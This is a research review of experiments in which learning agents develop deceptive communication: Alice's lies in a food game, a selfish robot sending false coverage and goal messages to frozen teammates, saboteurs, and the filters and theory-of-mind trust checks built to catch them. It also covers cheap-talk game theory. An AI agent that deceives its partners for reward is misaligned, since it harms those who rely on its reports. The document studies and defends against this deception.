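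In a three-agent game, Carol can also see Bob's grid and tell him where the food is. If she names the right tile, Alice names a wrong one, and Bob can't tell which of them to believe, he still finds the food half the time. With four agents, Bob would receive two honest messages that agree and one lie, so he could follow the majority. Having more partners therefore protects a liar from the effects of hunger but makes the liar easier to catch. The experiment had only two agents, so it tested neither effect.

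### The experiment

Pittaras gave Alice and Bob a grid of five tiles each. Alice trained from scratch for 100,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Bob did not learn and always behaved truthfully. Each item's nutrition equalled its reward, which lay between 0 and 1.

Bob sent and expected messages in one format, with the food's value entered at its tile. This biased Alice towards using the same format, so she did not have to invent a language. The shared format also makes her messages easy to score. The betrayal score uses each message as Alice intended it, before any noise. A separate "honesty" score covers messages that still match the food's true location when they arrive. A truthful message spoiled by noise is therefore neither honest nor a betrayal.

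As training went on, Alice's betrayal score rose and her honesty score fell. She earned more reward per step than Bob, whose honesty stayed high. Pittaras concludes that Alice learned to betray Bob because it brought her more reward, but calls these results preliminary. Pittaras plots them as smoothed curves without stating final rates, and does not report how many food items were in the pool or how many times training was repeated.

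Two other results fit this account less well. Bob's reward rose during training, though more slowly than Alice's, and both agents became less hungry. If Alice was sending Bob to empty tiles increasingly often, he should have been eating less. Pittaras suggests that Bob gained because Alice was getting better at the messaging protocol, and takes the falling hunger as a sign that both agents' messages were becoming more accurate. That would explain why Bob ate more, but it is hard to reconcile with a rising betrayal score.

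### Outscoring Bob without learning to lie

Bob is the only honest agent the study compares Alice with. Because only Alice received truthful messages, she would have outscored Bob even if her own messages had been random, provided she learned to follow his.

The two-item game shows how large this effect could be. The table leaves out hunger and assumes that Bob is honest and always probes the tile Alice names.

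| Alice's behaviour | Rounds per episode | Alice's items per episode | Bob's items per episode | Alice's items per round | Bob's items per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained: probes and messages at random | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Follows Bob's directions, sends random messages | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Follows Bob's directions, always lies | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
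| Follows Bob's directions, always honest | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If Alice has learned only to follow directions, she eats more than four times as much as Bob. Nearly all of her improvement, from 0.13 to 0.61 items per round, comes from listening to him. If she then learned to lie every time, she would eat about the same amount per round. Her reward per step, the experiment's measure, is therefore almost useless for distinguishing a deliberate liar from an agent whose messages mean nothing.

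Random messages could also account for the awkward results. In the table, Bob's food per round rises slightly, from 0.13 to 0.14 items, when Alice learns to follow directions, although her messages to him are no better than before. She clears the food faster, so less of the game is played with only one item left. Episodes also shrink from 7.5 rounds to 2.7. If hunger starts at zero in each episode, it would have less time to build up, and both agents would be less hungry on average. If Alice's lies had kept Bob from ever eating, his reward would have fallen to zero.

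Training also gives Alice only a weak reason to go beyond random messages. When Bob's grid contains a single item, a random message already sends him to the wrong tile four times out of five, so a deliberate lie would save the food only one time in five. Any benefit to Alice comes in a later round, whereas following Bob's directions rewards her immediately. PPO could plausibly learn to follow directions long before it learned to lie, and 100,000 steps may not have been enough for both.

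The best evidence that Alice learned to lie is the rise in her betrayal score. But a random sender also scores high, and its score depends on how much food is in play. If we count only rounds in which Bob's grid contains food, and let items share a tile, a random sender would score 58% with five items left in the pool and 80% with one. It would therefore seem to betray its partner more as food ran short. Pittaras lists more betrayal under scarcity as something to look for in future work, but the present scoring rule would show that pattern even in an agent that had learned nothing.

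Empty grids are also a problem for the test. When one item is left, one of the two grids must be empty, and any message about that grid fails because no tile in it holds food. Bob would sometimes have sent messages about Alice's grid when it was empty, yet his betrayal score was zero. Perhaps the program makes an exception for empty grids or never applied the test to Bob. If it counted such rounds against Alice, some of her betrayals were messages sent when no true message was possible.

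The game rewards lying to a trusting partner. In the table, the Alice who always lies gets twice as much food per episode as the honest one. But the experiment doesn't show whether the trained Alice learned this.

### Runs that would settle the question

The most useful control would be an honest Alice. A program would write truthful messages for her while PPO trained only her choice of tile. Her reward would measure what she could have earned by being honest with the same Bob. In this game, that is also what an all-honest pair earns.

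A second Alice should learn to find food in the same way but send random messages. This would show the betrayal score expected by chance and the reward she could get without learning to lie. The two Alices should be compared on food per episode, not food per step. In the table, random messages yield 1.6 items per episode and consistent lying yields 2.0. Kajić and colleagues ran similar controls in the earlier navigation game, comparing their agents with a receiver that got random messages and with a single agent that could see the goal itself. They also trained each setup for 20 million steps, 200 times as many as Alice had.

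Another method used by Kajić and colleagues would need no further training. They placed the goal at every possible location in turn and recorded which message their sender chose, to find out what its messages meant. One could similarly put a single item on each of Bob's five tiles in turn and see which tile Alice names. A sender that ignores the food would name the same tile every time, or one at random, and would be right one time in five on average. A consistent liar would never name the right tile. The test would at least show whether Alice's false messages depend on where the food is.

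To test whether Alice lies because of the extra food, one could retrain her in a game where uneaten food stays in the grid where it first landed, so that she gains nothing from Bob's missed meals.

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) offers a partial model for such comparisons. It reports training two groups of agents in a game where some players hide which side they are on. One group received the ordinary rewards and the other an added reward for deceptive actions, and the two then played against each other. The comparison isolates the effect of rewarding deception, but the ordinary group is not an honest baseline because nothing required it to be honest.

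All these runs would keep Bob frozen. If he could learn, he would stop trusting a partner who always lied. If Alice never named the right tile, he could rule out the tile she named and guess among the other four, finding a single item 25% of the time, compared with 20% if her messages were random. Alice's best way to keep a learning Bob from his food would therefore be to send messages that carry no information. Alice also never had the initial period of honest cooperation that the original proposal, *AI learns betrayal and how to avoid it*, called for.

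Pittaras also used the trained Alice's games to build a betrayal detector. The labels came from the same scoring rule, so any random messages that the rule mistook for betrayal would have gone into the detector's training data. Pittaras promised to release the environment, and the code is on GitHub, according to Pittaras's page *AI Safety Activities*. Pittaras has since published on classifying the causes of AI incidents, but not a larger version of this experiment.

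## What does one selfish agent gain by lying to a cooperative team?

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published two years before Pittaras's food game, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) put a selfish learner into a team that had already learned to cooperate. Their simulated robots trained for millions of steps, far longer than Pittaras's Alice. Blumenkamp and Prorok also ran two controls that Pittaras did not. They switched off the selfish agent's messages in one and removed its reason to lie in the other.

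### Three tasks and a shared channel

In the coverage task, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid with obstacles on 40% of its cells. An agent gets 1 point for each cell it is the first to enter. In split coverage, a wall with a single gap divides the grid in two. The agents all start on the left, and only new cells on the right earn points. In path planning, 16 agents share a 12-by-12 grid laid out like a warehouse. Over 50 time steps, each agent gets 1 point for every step it spends on its own goal cell. Two agents cannot occupy the same cell.

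Each agent sees only the cells around it. In the coverage tasks, it knows where it has been but not where the others have been, and in path planning, it does not see the other agents. It has to get this information from messages.

An agent's network first encodes the agent's observation as a list of numbers, which is the agent's message. A graph neural network, which passes information between linked neighbours, then combines the messages from agents within range. It can do this several times, so that information also arrives from agents further away. A final layer turns the result into probabilities for the agent's next move.

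The messages have no fixed format. They acquire meaning because the whole link from one agent's message to another agent's move is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the message would alter the move and adjust the sender accordingly. Researchers had usually trained selfish agents as separate learners, which breaks this link. Blumenkamp and Prorok kept it while giving each agent its own reward. Most research on such communication channels still concerns teams with a common goal, and *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) describes cooperative scenarios as the most relevant setting for communication.

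### Two policy gradients

Training has three stages. In the first, all the agents are cooperative and share one set of parameters, θ. Each agent i contributes the gradient

gᵢ = E[ Σⱼ ∇θ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) Aᵢ(s) ].

Here πⱼ(aⱼ | z) is the probability that agent j takes action aⱼ given z, the observations of all the agents. The advantage Aᵢ(s) measures how much better agent i did than expected in state s. Because the sum covers every agent j, an action by one agent becomes more likely if it led to a good return for another. Adding up all the agents' gradients credits each action with the whole team's advantage, so training increases the team's total reward.

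In the second stage, a selfish agent, n, replaces one member of the team. The others become frozen partners, and the selfish agent follows the gradient

gₙ = E[ Σⱼ ∇θₙ log πⱼ(aⱼ | z) Aₙ(s) ].

Now only the selfish agent's own advantage counts, and only its own parameters, θₙ, change, but the sum still covers everyone's actions. A teammate's action depends on θₙ only through the selfish agent's messages, so the terms for teammates' actions train the selfish agent to send messages that lead them to act to its benefit. If it tends to do well after a teammate turns back from a corridor, the update changes its messages to make turning back more likely. The formula contains no reward for harming anyone or for saying anything false.

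Alice in the food game had to discover the effect of her messages by trial and error, whereas the selfish agent's training algorithm can trace the effect of that agent's messages through its teammates' networks. The experiment therefore measures what an agent can learn with inside knowledge of its partners during training. An outsider would probably learn more slowly. The selfish agent also trained for longer than the team had: 40 million steps against 20 million in coverage, 15 million against 2 million in split coverage, and 35 million against 16 million in path planning.

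In the third stage, the team resumes training with the selfish agent still present.

### What the lies earned

Blumenkamp and Prorok tested the trained agents over 100 episodes of each task. The table gives the average return per agent. "Muted" means they cut communication between the selfish agent and the team but let the teammates communicate with each other.

| Agents | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
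|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team, messages on | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
| Cooperative team, messages off | 63.2 | 38.9 | 22.4 |
| Selfish agent, messages on | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Its teammates | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Selfish agent, muted | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Its teammates | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Selfish agent, after the team adapts | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| Its teammates | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |

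When one agent lied, its teammates did worse than a cooperative team with no messages. They had learned to rely on messages, and because their policies were frozen, they could not learn to ignore them.

The selfish agent's gain depends on the baseline. The first row below gives the gains Blumenkamp and Prorok reported. The other two rows are new calculations from their returns.

| Selfish agent with messages, compared with | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
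|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent, muted | +128% | +229% | +112% |
| The teammates it deceived | +127% | +161% | +324% |
| A member of the cooperative team | +55% | +72% | +30% |

In path planning, the selfish agent earned more than four times as much as the teammates it deceived, but only 30% more than a member of the cooperative team. Most of the gap between the agent and its teammates came from the teammates' losses.

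The muted agent is a weak baseline because its policy trained with the channel open, and the test closed the channel without letting it adjust. Blumenkamp and Prorok write in *Adversarial Comms*, the code for the study, that the muted test cuts communication between the selfish agent and the team, which seems to mean in both directions. If so, the muted agent could not receive its teammates' messages either, and some of the 128% would come from receiving messages rather than from lying. The same problem affects the comparison between Alice and Bob in the food game.

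A better baseline would be the same selfish agent sending true messages. Piazza and Behzadan (2023) came close to this in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, when they reran the coverage experiment with the published code and made the selfish agent send the team correct messages. The team did about as well as when the agent sent nothing, so they concluded that the false messages, rather than the presence of a selfish agent, caused most of the team's loss. They don't report what the selfish agent earned when it sent correct messages. But if the agents cover nearly the whole grid either way, and the team's share is the same, the selfish agent's share must be too. In coverage, then, the selfish agent's score when it sends nothing is probably a reasonable substitute for the missing figure.

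*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing learned communication by removing, delaying, corrupting and restricting messages. Muting tests only removal. Replacing the lies with random messages would have shown how much of the gain depended on the lies' content.

### Did the group lose anything?

The cooperative team's average score of 67.1 in the table for coverage is probably for five agents rather than six, because the code's instructions describe testing the team with the selfish agent disabled. The grid has about 346 free cells, and each gives a point only once, so six agents could average no more than about 58. Five agents averaging 67.1 would collect about 336 points, or nearly every free cell.

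The liar's apparent effect on the group's total depends heavily on the number of agents. Six agents scoring 67.1 each would total 403 points, so adding the liar would seem to cut the total by 18%. With five agents, the total barely changes. It is 336 without the selfish agent, 332 when it lies, 339 when it is muted and 337 after the team adapts. In split coverage, all four totals are about 265.

In both coverage tasks, the group eventually visits almost every cell, and the lies mainly affect who gets the points. In coverage, the selfish agent gains 58 points when the channel is opened, and its five teammates lose 65 points between them. In split coverage, the selfish agent gains about 63 points and its teammates lose about the same.

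The table therefore understates the liar's advantage over a full team of honest agents. Six honest agents could average at most 58 points in coverage. In split coverage, where the right half has no more than 288 cells, they could average at most 48. The selfish agent beat these limits by 80% and 89%, compared with the 55% and 72% advantages in the table.

In path planning, unlike in the coverage tasks, an agent does not score by taking points from another. When the selfish agent can send messages, it spends 20 more steps at its goal, while its 15 teammates lose a combined 287 steps, about 14 for each step it gains. The group's total is 63% lower than that of 16 agents averaging 29.1, or 61% lower if that average came from only 15 agents. Both figures are much larger than the group's loss in the coverage tasks.

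Final scores also don't show how long the work took. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, repeated the coverage task with a modified network and a full cooperative team of six for comparison. After 345 steps, each member of the cooperative team had covered 16.4% of the free cells on average. A lying agent had covered 43.1%, which is 163% more, while its teammates had covered 10.0% each. In total, the group with the liar had covered about 93% of the cells by then, compared with 98% for the cooperative team. The gap was larger after 58 steps, when a perfect team would have finished. The group with the liar had covered only 44.5%, and the cooperative team 71.9%. The task was to cover the grid as quickly as possible, so the lies harmed the group.

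### Were the messages false?

A message in this experiment is a list of numbers, so nobody can tell by reading it whether it is true. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. They trained it on 50,000 examples, all from cooperative agents, and tested it on messages it had not seen.

The decoder reconstructed the cooperative agents' observations much more accurately than the selfish agent's. The selfish agent's decoded messages showed a false record of where it had been in the coverage tasks and the wrong goal in path planning.

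The selfish agent's teammates were frozen, so they still interpreted every message according to the code they had learned among honest agents. The decoder had learned that code too, so its reading of a message should be close to theirs. A poor reconstruction therefore suggests that the message misled the teammates, even if the selfish agent was using a different code. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained another decoder on the output of the graph network, to reconstruct each agent's picture of what the whole group had covered. When the selfish agent could communicate, its teammates' pictures contained false information.

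This is betrayal in the sense used here, because the teammates relied on false reports and earned less reward as a result. It is also better evidence than Pittaras's betrayal score, which an agent sending random messages could match. The decoder does not show which kind of lie the selfish agent preferred. The obvious strategy is to claim to have visited cells that it had not, which would keep teammates away from them, but Blumenkamp and Prorok do not sort the false reports by type.

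### A grid with nothing to fight over

To test whether competition caused the lying, Blumenkamp and Prorok put the selfish agent in one half of a divided grid and the team in the other. The agents could still communicate across the wall, and the teammates' policies were still frozen. The only important change was that the selfish agent and the team could no longer take cells from each other.

During training, the selfish agent learned to cover its own half, while the team's return stayed level. In the final test, each side did as well without the selfish agent's messages as with them. When the selfish agent shared a half with the team, its return rose during training as the team's fell, and cutting off its messages made a large difference.

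The control supports the resource-contention explanation from the food game, and it is stronger evidence than the calculation there because Blumenkamp and Prorok trained agents under both conditions. The equal scores show that false messages brought no benefit. The messages may still have been false, because a selfish agent in its own half has no reason either to lie or to keep its messages accurate.

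Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that this kind of lying emerges when agents draw rewards from a finite pool or compete for resources. Agents can compete for resources even when they have separate goals and separate rewards. In path planning, for example, they need the same corridors, so a selfish agent can gain by getting others out of its way.

### What happens when the team can learn

In the third stage, the advantage reversed. The selfish agent's return fell from 103.7 to 32.9 in coverage, from 90.9 to 10.4 in split coverage and from 37.7 to 5.6 in path planning. Its teammates recovered to between 91% and 96% of the cooperative team's average.

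The selfish agent now earned 28% less in coverage, 62% less in split coverage and 69% less in path planning than it had when muted, so the team had done more than undo the effect of the lies. The team may have learned to infer the truth from them, since a liar that always misreports in the same way still reveals information. Or the teammates may have learned to reach cells and corridors before the selfish agent did. The averages are consistent with either explanation.

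Only one side learns during the recovery, as in the original deception, and in each stage the side that is still learning wins. When Piazza and Behzadan repeated the three stages, they held the selfish policy fixed while the team adapted, so the team learned to beat one particular liar that could not change its lies in response. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work.

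Experiments with a saboteur, rather than a self-interested liar, suggest that the contest would continue. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to send messages that lowered its team's reward. In a task where predators have to catch prey together, its messages cut the team's return by 40% in one version and 33% in another. At the start of its training, its messages were close to random noise and did little damage, so the content of the lies mattered.

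Xue and colleagues then froze the saboteur and trained a filter to detect and repair its messages, which restored the team's return to nearly its original level. When they froze the filter instead and let the saboteur learn again, the return fell by about 30% and 20%. Training the two sides in turn, each against a mixture of the other's earlier policies, produced a modestly better defence, raising the expected return by 2% and 11% over a filter trained the ordinary way.

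### Filtering messages by their content

A team could also protect itself without learning how a particular liar behaves. Mitchell and colleagues reasoned that nearby agents see much of the same area, so their honest messages should agree in predictable ways. Each agent uses the other messages and the agents' positions to estimate the probability that a neighbour's message is truthful, then weights the message by that probability.

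The filter reduced the area the selfish agent covered from 430% to 82% of an average teammate's. It had almost no effect on a team with no selfish member, whereas taking the median of the neighbours' messages removed most of the useful information along with the lies.

But that selfish agent had trained against a team with no filter. Another one, trained with the filter in place, learned lies that were harder to distinguish from honest messages and covered 238% as much area as an average teammate. Even so, the group covered more ground in the first 58 steps than it had with the original liar and no filter, because a message that has to look plausible can do less damage.

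### Judging teammates by their actions

In 2023, Piazza and Behzadan proposed a defence that checks whether an agent's actions match its reports. They describe it as a form of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. Agents use it at test time, while performing the task, and need no further training.

Suppose agent i receives an observation from agent j. Agent i feeds that observation into its own policy to find out what it would do in j's place. It then watches j's next move and calculates

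ρ̂ = V(sⱼ, πᵢ(sⱼ)) − V(sⱼ, πⱼ(sⱼ)),

where sⱼ is the observation that j reported, and V is the estimated value of taking an action there. The first term uses the action agent i would have chosen, and the second uses the action j took. If the difference is below a threshold, i counts the move as consistent with the report. An agent that reports unexplored cells to its left but walks right would fail the test if going right looked much worse.

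An agent's trust in a teammate is the probability that the agent will use the teammate's next message. Every agent begins an episode trusting all the others completely. A consistent move by a teammate raises the agent's trust in proportion to how often that teammate has been consistent so far, and an inconsistent move lowers it in the same way.

Piazza and Behzadan tested their theory-of-mind defence on the coverage task, with one selfish agent and three cooperative ones. Against the original lies, it did about as well as a simple filter that rejects messages unlike those in its training data. They then let the team adapt to the selfish agent, which also changed how the honest agents encoded their messages. The filter stopped working because it rejected many honest messages. The theory-of-mind defence was unaffected because it relies on agents' actions rather than how they encode messages.

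The comparison is limited because the filter was much simpler than the one Mitchell and colleagues built, although Piazza and Behzadan expect that one to fail in the same way. The adapted team can also already cope with this liar, so a defence mainly has to avoid disrupting the team.

The defence also labelled cooperative agents untrustworthy more often than it labelled the selfish one trustworthy. Mislabelling cooperative agents harms a team that depends on sharing information, though the defence became more accurate as an episode went on.

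The test also requires an agent to put itself in a teammate's place, which it can do only if both run the same policy or it has access to the teammate's policy. Agents must send their actual observations rather than just an encoding of them, and Piazza and Behzadan assume that an outside authority can verify where each agent is. The test also cannot distinguish lying from selfishness, so an agent that reports truthfully but acts for itself may fail it and lose the trust of teammates who would have benefited from its reports.

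A liar could try to pass the test by reporting an observation that would justify the selfish move it is about to make. This would restrict its lies, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. The selfish agent had learned to lie before the defence existed, so it could not adapt.

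## How much conflict of interest can honest messages survive?

The selfish robot that Blumenkamp and Prorok trained lost its advantage once its teammates could learn. A listener that learns stops acting on messages that lower its reward, and the sender then gains nothing by sending them. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a sender can still tell a listener that understands its motives. They studied cheap talk, meaning messages that do not directly affect anyone's reward, bind nobody and cannot be checked when they are sent.

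### A sender with a bias

A sender observes a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message. A receiver reads the message and chooses a number y. The receiver wants y to match θ and loses (y − θ)². The sender wants y to exceed θ by a fixed bias b and loses (y − θ − b)². The bias measures the conflict of interest, and at b = 0 the two players want the same thing.

Complete honesty is unstable whenever the sender's bias b is above zero. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would report θ + b instead of the true state θ. A receiver that noticed would subtract b, which would give the sender a reason to add 2b, and so on.

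Vaguer messages can hold. Suppose the sender says only whether θ is "low" or "high", with the boundary at t. The receiver's best choice is the middle of the interval, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". The sender will keep to this code only if it is indifferent between the two messages when θ is exactly t. At that point it wants t + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the receiver's two choices:

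t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, so t = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. A sender that sees 0.2 wants the receiver to choose 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the sender truthfully says "low". A larger bias shrinks the "low" interval, and when b is 0.25 or higher, the interval is gone and no message is informative.

A smaller bias leaves room for more messages. Each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, so N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates game theory into reinforcement learning terms, uses this bound to show how little a large vocabulary helps. A bias of 0.05 permits three distinguishable messages and 0.1 permits two, however many symbols the channel can carry.

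The table gives each side's average loss when b = 0.1, calculated from the payoffs above. A trusting receiver treats every report as true.

| Situation | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sender, trusting receiver | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Sender overstates by 0.1, trusting receiver | 0.0003 | 0.0093 |
| Two-message equilibrium | 0.0408 | 0.0308 |
| No informative messages | 0.0933 | 0.0833 |

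The sender does better by lying if the receiver trusts it. But once the receiver understands the sender's motives, the sender loses about four times as much as it would if it were honest and believed. In this equilibrium, the receiver loses more than three times as much as it would by believing the exaggeration, because the vague messages leave it with a larger error than the lie would. Both would do better if the sender could commit to telling the truth.

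The two-message equilibrium involves no deception. "Low" means below 0.3, and the receiver understands it that way. The sender withholds the exact value but does not create a false belief.

### Babbling

Whatever the bias, there is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's messages are unrelated to θ and the receiver ignores them and chooses 0.5 every time. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the messages carry no information for the receiver to use and the sender cannot influence a receiver that ignores them.

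Babbling is an equilibrium even when the players' interests coincide. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a sender sees which of two equally likely states has occurred, and both players earn 1 point if the receiver's action matches the state. They average 0.5 points when babbling and 1 point with a two-symbol code, so both would prefer the code.

For a learning agent, a cheap-talk channel is an extra output that affects reward only through what the listener does. If the listener ignores it, every message earns the sender the same reward, so training does not favour any message over another. Training may therefore have worked correctly even if the channel ends up silent or ignored. When the agents' interests conflict strongly enough, this is the only stable outcome, and a wider channel or longer training would not change it. The same outcome can also occur when their interests coincide, but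 then the agents have settled on a poor equilibrium and could do better. An experimenter cannot distinguish these two cases from the unused channel alone.

Garrido-Merchán goes further, arguing that no architecture can exceed the bound on distinguishable messages because a code that is not an equilibrium will not survive training. The argument holds for any particular code, but it doesn't show that the agents will exchange no more information than the bound allows.

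### A sender that never settles

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study a Q-learning sender in the Crawford-Sobel game, and limit θ to 21 evenly spaced values in their simulations. Their idealised receiver always knows the sender's current policy and responds to it optimally, but does not try to influence what the sender learns.

When the sender and receiver had the same interests, the sender moved away from babbling in all 1,000 runs. The final policies achieved at least 98% of the gain that complete honesty would have brought over babbling. Suppose the sender happens to send one message slightly more often when θ is 0.2. The receiver then moves its choice slightly towards 0.2 whenever it gets that message. This makes the message more rewarding at 0.2, so the sender uses it there even more often. The process depends on the receiver reacting immediately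 to every small shift. A receiver that also had to learn might miss the early shifts, which could be why messages between learning agents so often remain uninformative.

None of the runs reached complete honesty, even when the sender started out completely honest. A Q-learning sender explores, so some of its messages are random. The receiver learns to move its choice towards 0.5 in response, and the sender then does better by reporting a more extreme value than the true one to offset this. The sender therefore makes false reports even though its interests match the receiver's exactly. When the sender instead reduced its exploration very slowly, it nearly always found the fully honest code.

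With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, the sender never settled. Calvano and colleagues prove that, with 21 values, no equilibrium is a stable end point for this learner once the bias exceeds 0.025. In their simulations, the sender grouped the highest values under one or more stable messages. Below a cut-off, nearly every value had its own message, but the sender kept learning to use the message belonging to a higher value. As values shifted to higher messages, the lowest message fell out of use. The receiver came to treat it as uninformative and answered it with a choice near 0.5, so the sender began using it for middle values, and the cycle continued.

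The cycling messages were highly informative because the receiver kept up with every change, and both players averaged higher payoffs than in the best equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel's limit therefore applies to fixed codes, and a pair whose code keeps changing can exceed it.

The sender in these cycles exaggerated constantly but did not mislead the receiver, which discounted each exaggeration as soon as it appeared. A slower receiver would still interpret messages by their old meanings, so exaggeration could deceive it until it caught up. Calvano and colleagues expect that such a receiver would get less information and that communication might collapse into babbling. They also cite 2023 simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides learned and still exchanged a good deal of information.

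### Selfish negotiators

Earlier experiments with neural networks had produced a bleaker result. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. The pool held up to five of each, and each agent had private values for them, from 0 to 10 per item. The agents took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they reached the turn limit without agreeing, both got nothing. The limit varied randomly between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit the first agent could stall and then make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept.

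The agents could use up to two channels. One showed each proposal to the partner, and a proposal bound the agent that made it. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were cheap talk. When the proposal channel was closed, proposals still determined the division, but partners could not see them. Selfish agents received only the value of their own items, while prosocial agents received the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows the average share of the maximum joint reward that each kind of pair achieved over 20 training runs. For selfish pairs with visible proposals, it shows the range covering the middle half of games.

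| Open channels | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.81–0.95 | 0.93 |
| Cheap talk only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Neither | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Selfish agents compromised when they could see each other's proposals. By the end of a negotiation, the first agent had given up 0.24 of the available value compared with its opening proposal, and the second 0.18. Cheap talk alone was no better for them than having no channel.

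The selfish agents repeated a single symbol in most of their messages, whatever items were in the pool, and did not use cheap talk to lie. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the agents' private values from their messages. For the selfish pair, it was right 21% of the time about one agent and 25% about the other, compared with 20% by chance. For the prosocial pair, it was right 81% of the time about one agent and 26% about the other, so one agent had become the speaker and the other the listener.

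The rules largely explain why the agents did not communicate. When proposals are hidden, a selfish agent does best to claim everything, whatever it has told its partner, and the agents did claim everything on every turn. The partner therefore has no reason to believe any message about the proposal. Cao and colleagues also suspect that agents had no incentive to be truthful because they could not remember earlier games and so could not punish a lie. They take their result to agree with Crawford and Sobel, whom they read as predicting no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, but the theory still allows two distinct messages at b = 0.1.

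In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one selfish agent against a community of ten partners, some of them prosocial. When they tested it against the prosocial partners with only cheap talk available, it took between 97% and 100% of the value it could get. They found no sign that it had used messages to do so, which suggests that an agent can exploit a cooperative partner without deceiving it.

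### Turning up the conflict

In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) varied the conflict of interest in a game where a sender and a receiver each have a target on a circle. The receiver chooses a point, and each player's loss is the angle between that point and their own target. The players' interests are identical when the targets are 0° apart and opposed when they are 180° apart. Without communication, each player loses 90° on average.

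Selfish agents trained with standard methods can learn to communicate despite a substantial conflict of interest. In an experiment with seven levels of conflict, communication weakened as the sender's and receiver's targets moved apart and was negligible by 120°. This fits a simple calculation. If the sender's messages let the receiver hit its own target exactly, the receiver loses nothing and the sender loses the angle between the targets. The sender is then better off than with no communication only if that angle is less than 90°.

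Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication, which benefits both players, from manipulation, which benefits one at the other's expense. Their baseline is the 90° loss that occurs without communication. Unlike the honest baselines, it tests whether the listener would have done better without messages. A listener can pass this test and still do much worse than it would with an honest sender.

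They also tried to reproduce the cheap-talk result of Cao and colleagues in the negotiation game, but could not. In their runs one agent dominated the other, and the dominant agent did better by hiding its proposals. After a small change to the rules, the selfish agents did communicate. They conclude that communication emerges in this game only if both agents benefit from it.

### Robots that hid their food

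Biologists had seen signals become misleading a decade earlier, in simulated robots that evolved rather than learned. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), colonies of ten robots searched an arena for food. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots could also switch on a blue light visible to the others, without penalty. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that drew others to the food might lose its place.

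Floreano and colleagues bred the robots for 500 generations, copying and mutating the genomes of successful ones. Each colony consisted of either clones or unrelated robots, and the researchers selected either the best individuals or robots from the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times. Unrelated robots selected for their own performance are the closest match to self-interested agents, and the food they collected corresponds to reward.

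In the other three combinations, colonies did better with blue lights than control colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. Clones selected at the colony level evolved to signal near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in 8. Clones signalled usefully even when the researchers selected individuals, because a robot that helped its colony was helping copies of its own genome. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) states more generally that a swarm does its task better when each robot's interest more closely matches the group's welfare.

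Unrelated robots selected as individuals evolved to emit blue light far from the food in all 20 runs. In 17 of those runs, robots were nevertheless attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues trace this attraction to the early generations, when robots lit up at random. Because robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there, and robots that approached it fed sooner. Once this attraction was common, a robot could reduce crowding at the food by lighting up elsewhere.

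These colonies collected less food than the controls without lights. Misleading signals may have helped a robot compete with others in its colony, but the average robot would have been better off if none of them could signal. The experiment did not compare a deceptive robot with an honest one in the same colony.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, measured how much the robots' blue light revealed about the food's location. Their index is 0 if the light comes equally from all directions relative to the food, and 1 if it always comes from a predictable direction. Among unrelated robots selected as individuals, the index rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, then fell steeply as robots evolved to turn off their lights near the food.

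The lights still gave away some information about where the food was. The index never reached zero, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light to the end of the 500 generations. Mitri and colleagues explain that the pressure to hide food depends on how strongly other robots respond to the light. When blue light is a good guide to food, robots follow it, and a robot that lights up at the food soon has competitors. When most robots stay dark near food, others respond less to the light, so a robot that still lights up there loses little. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there.

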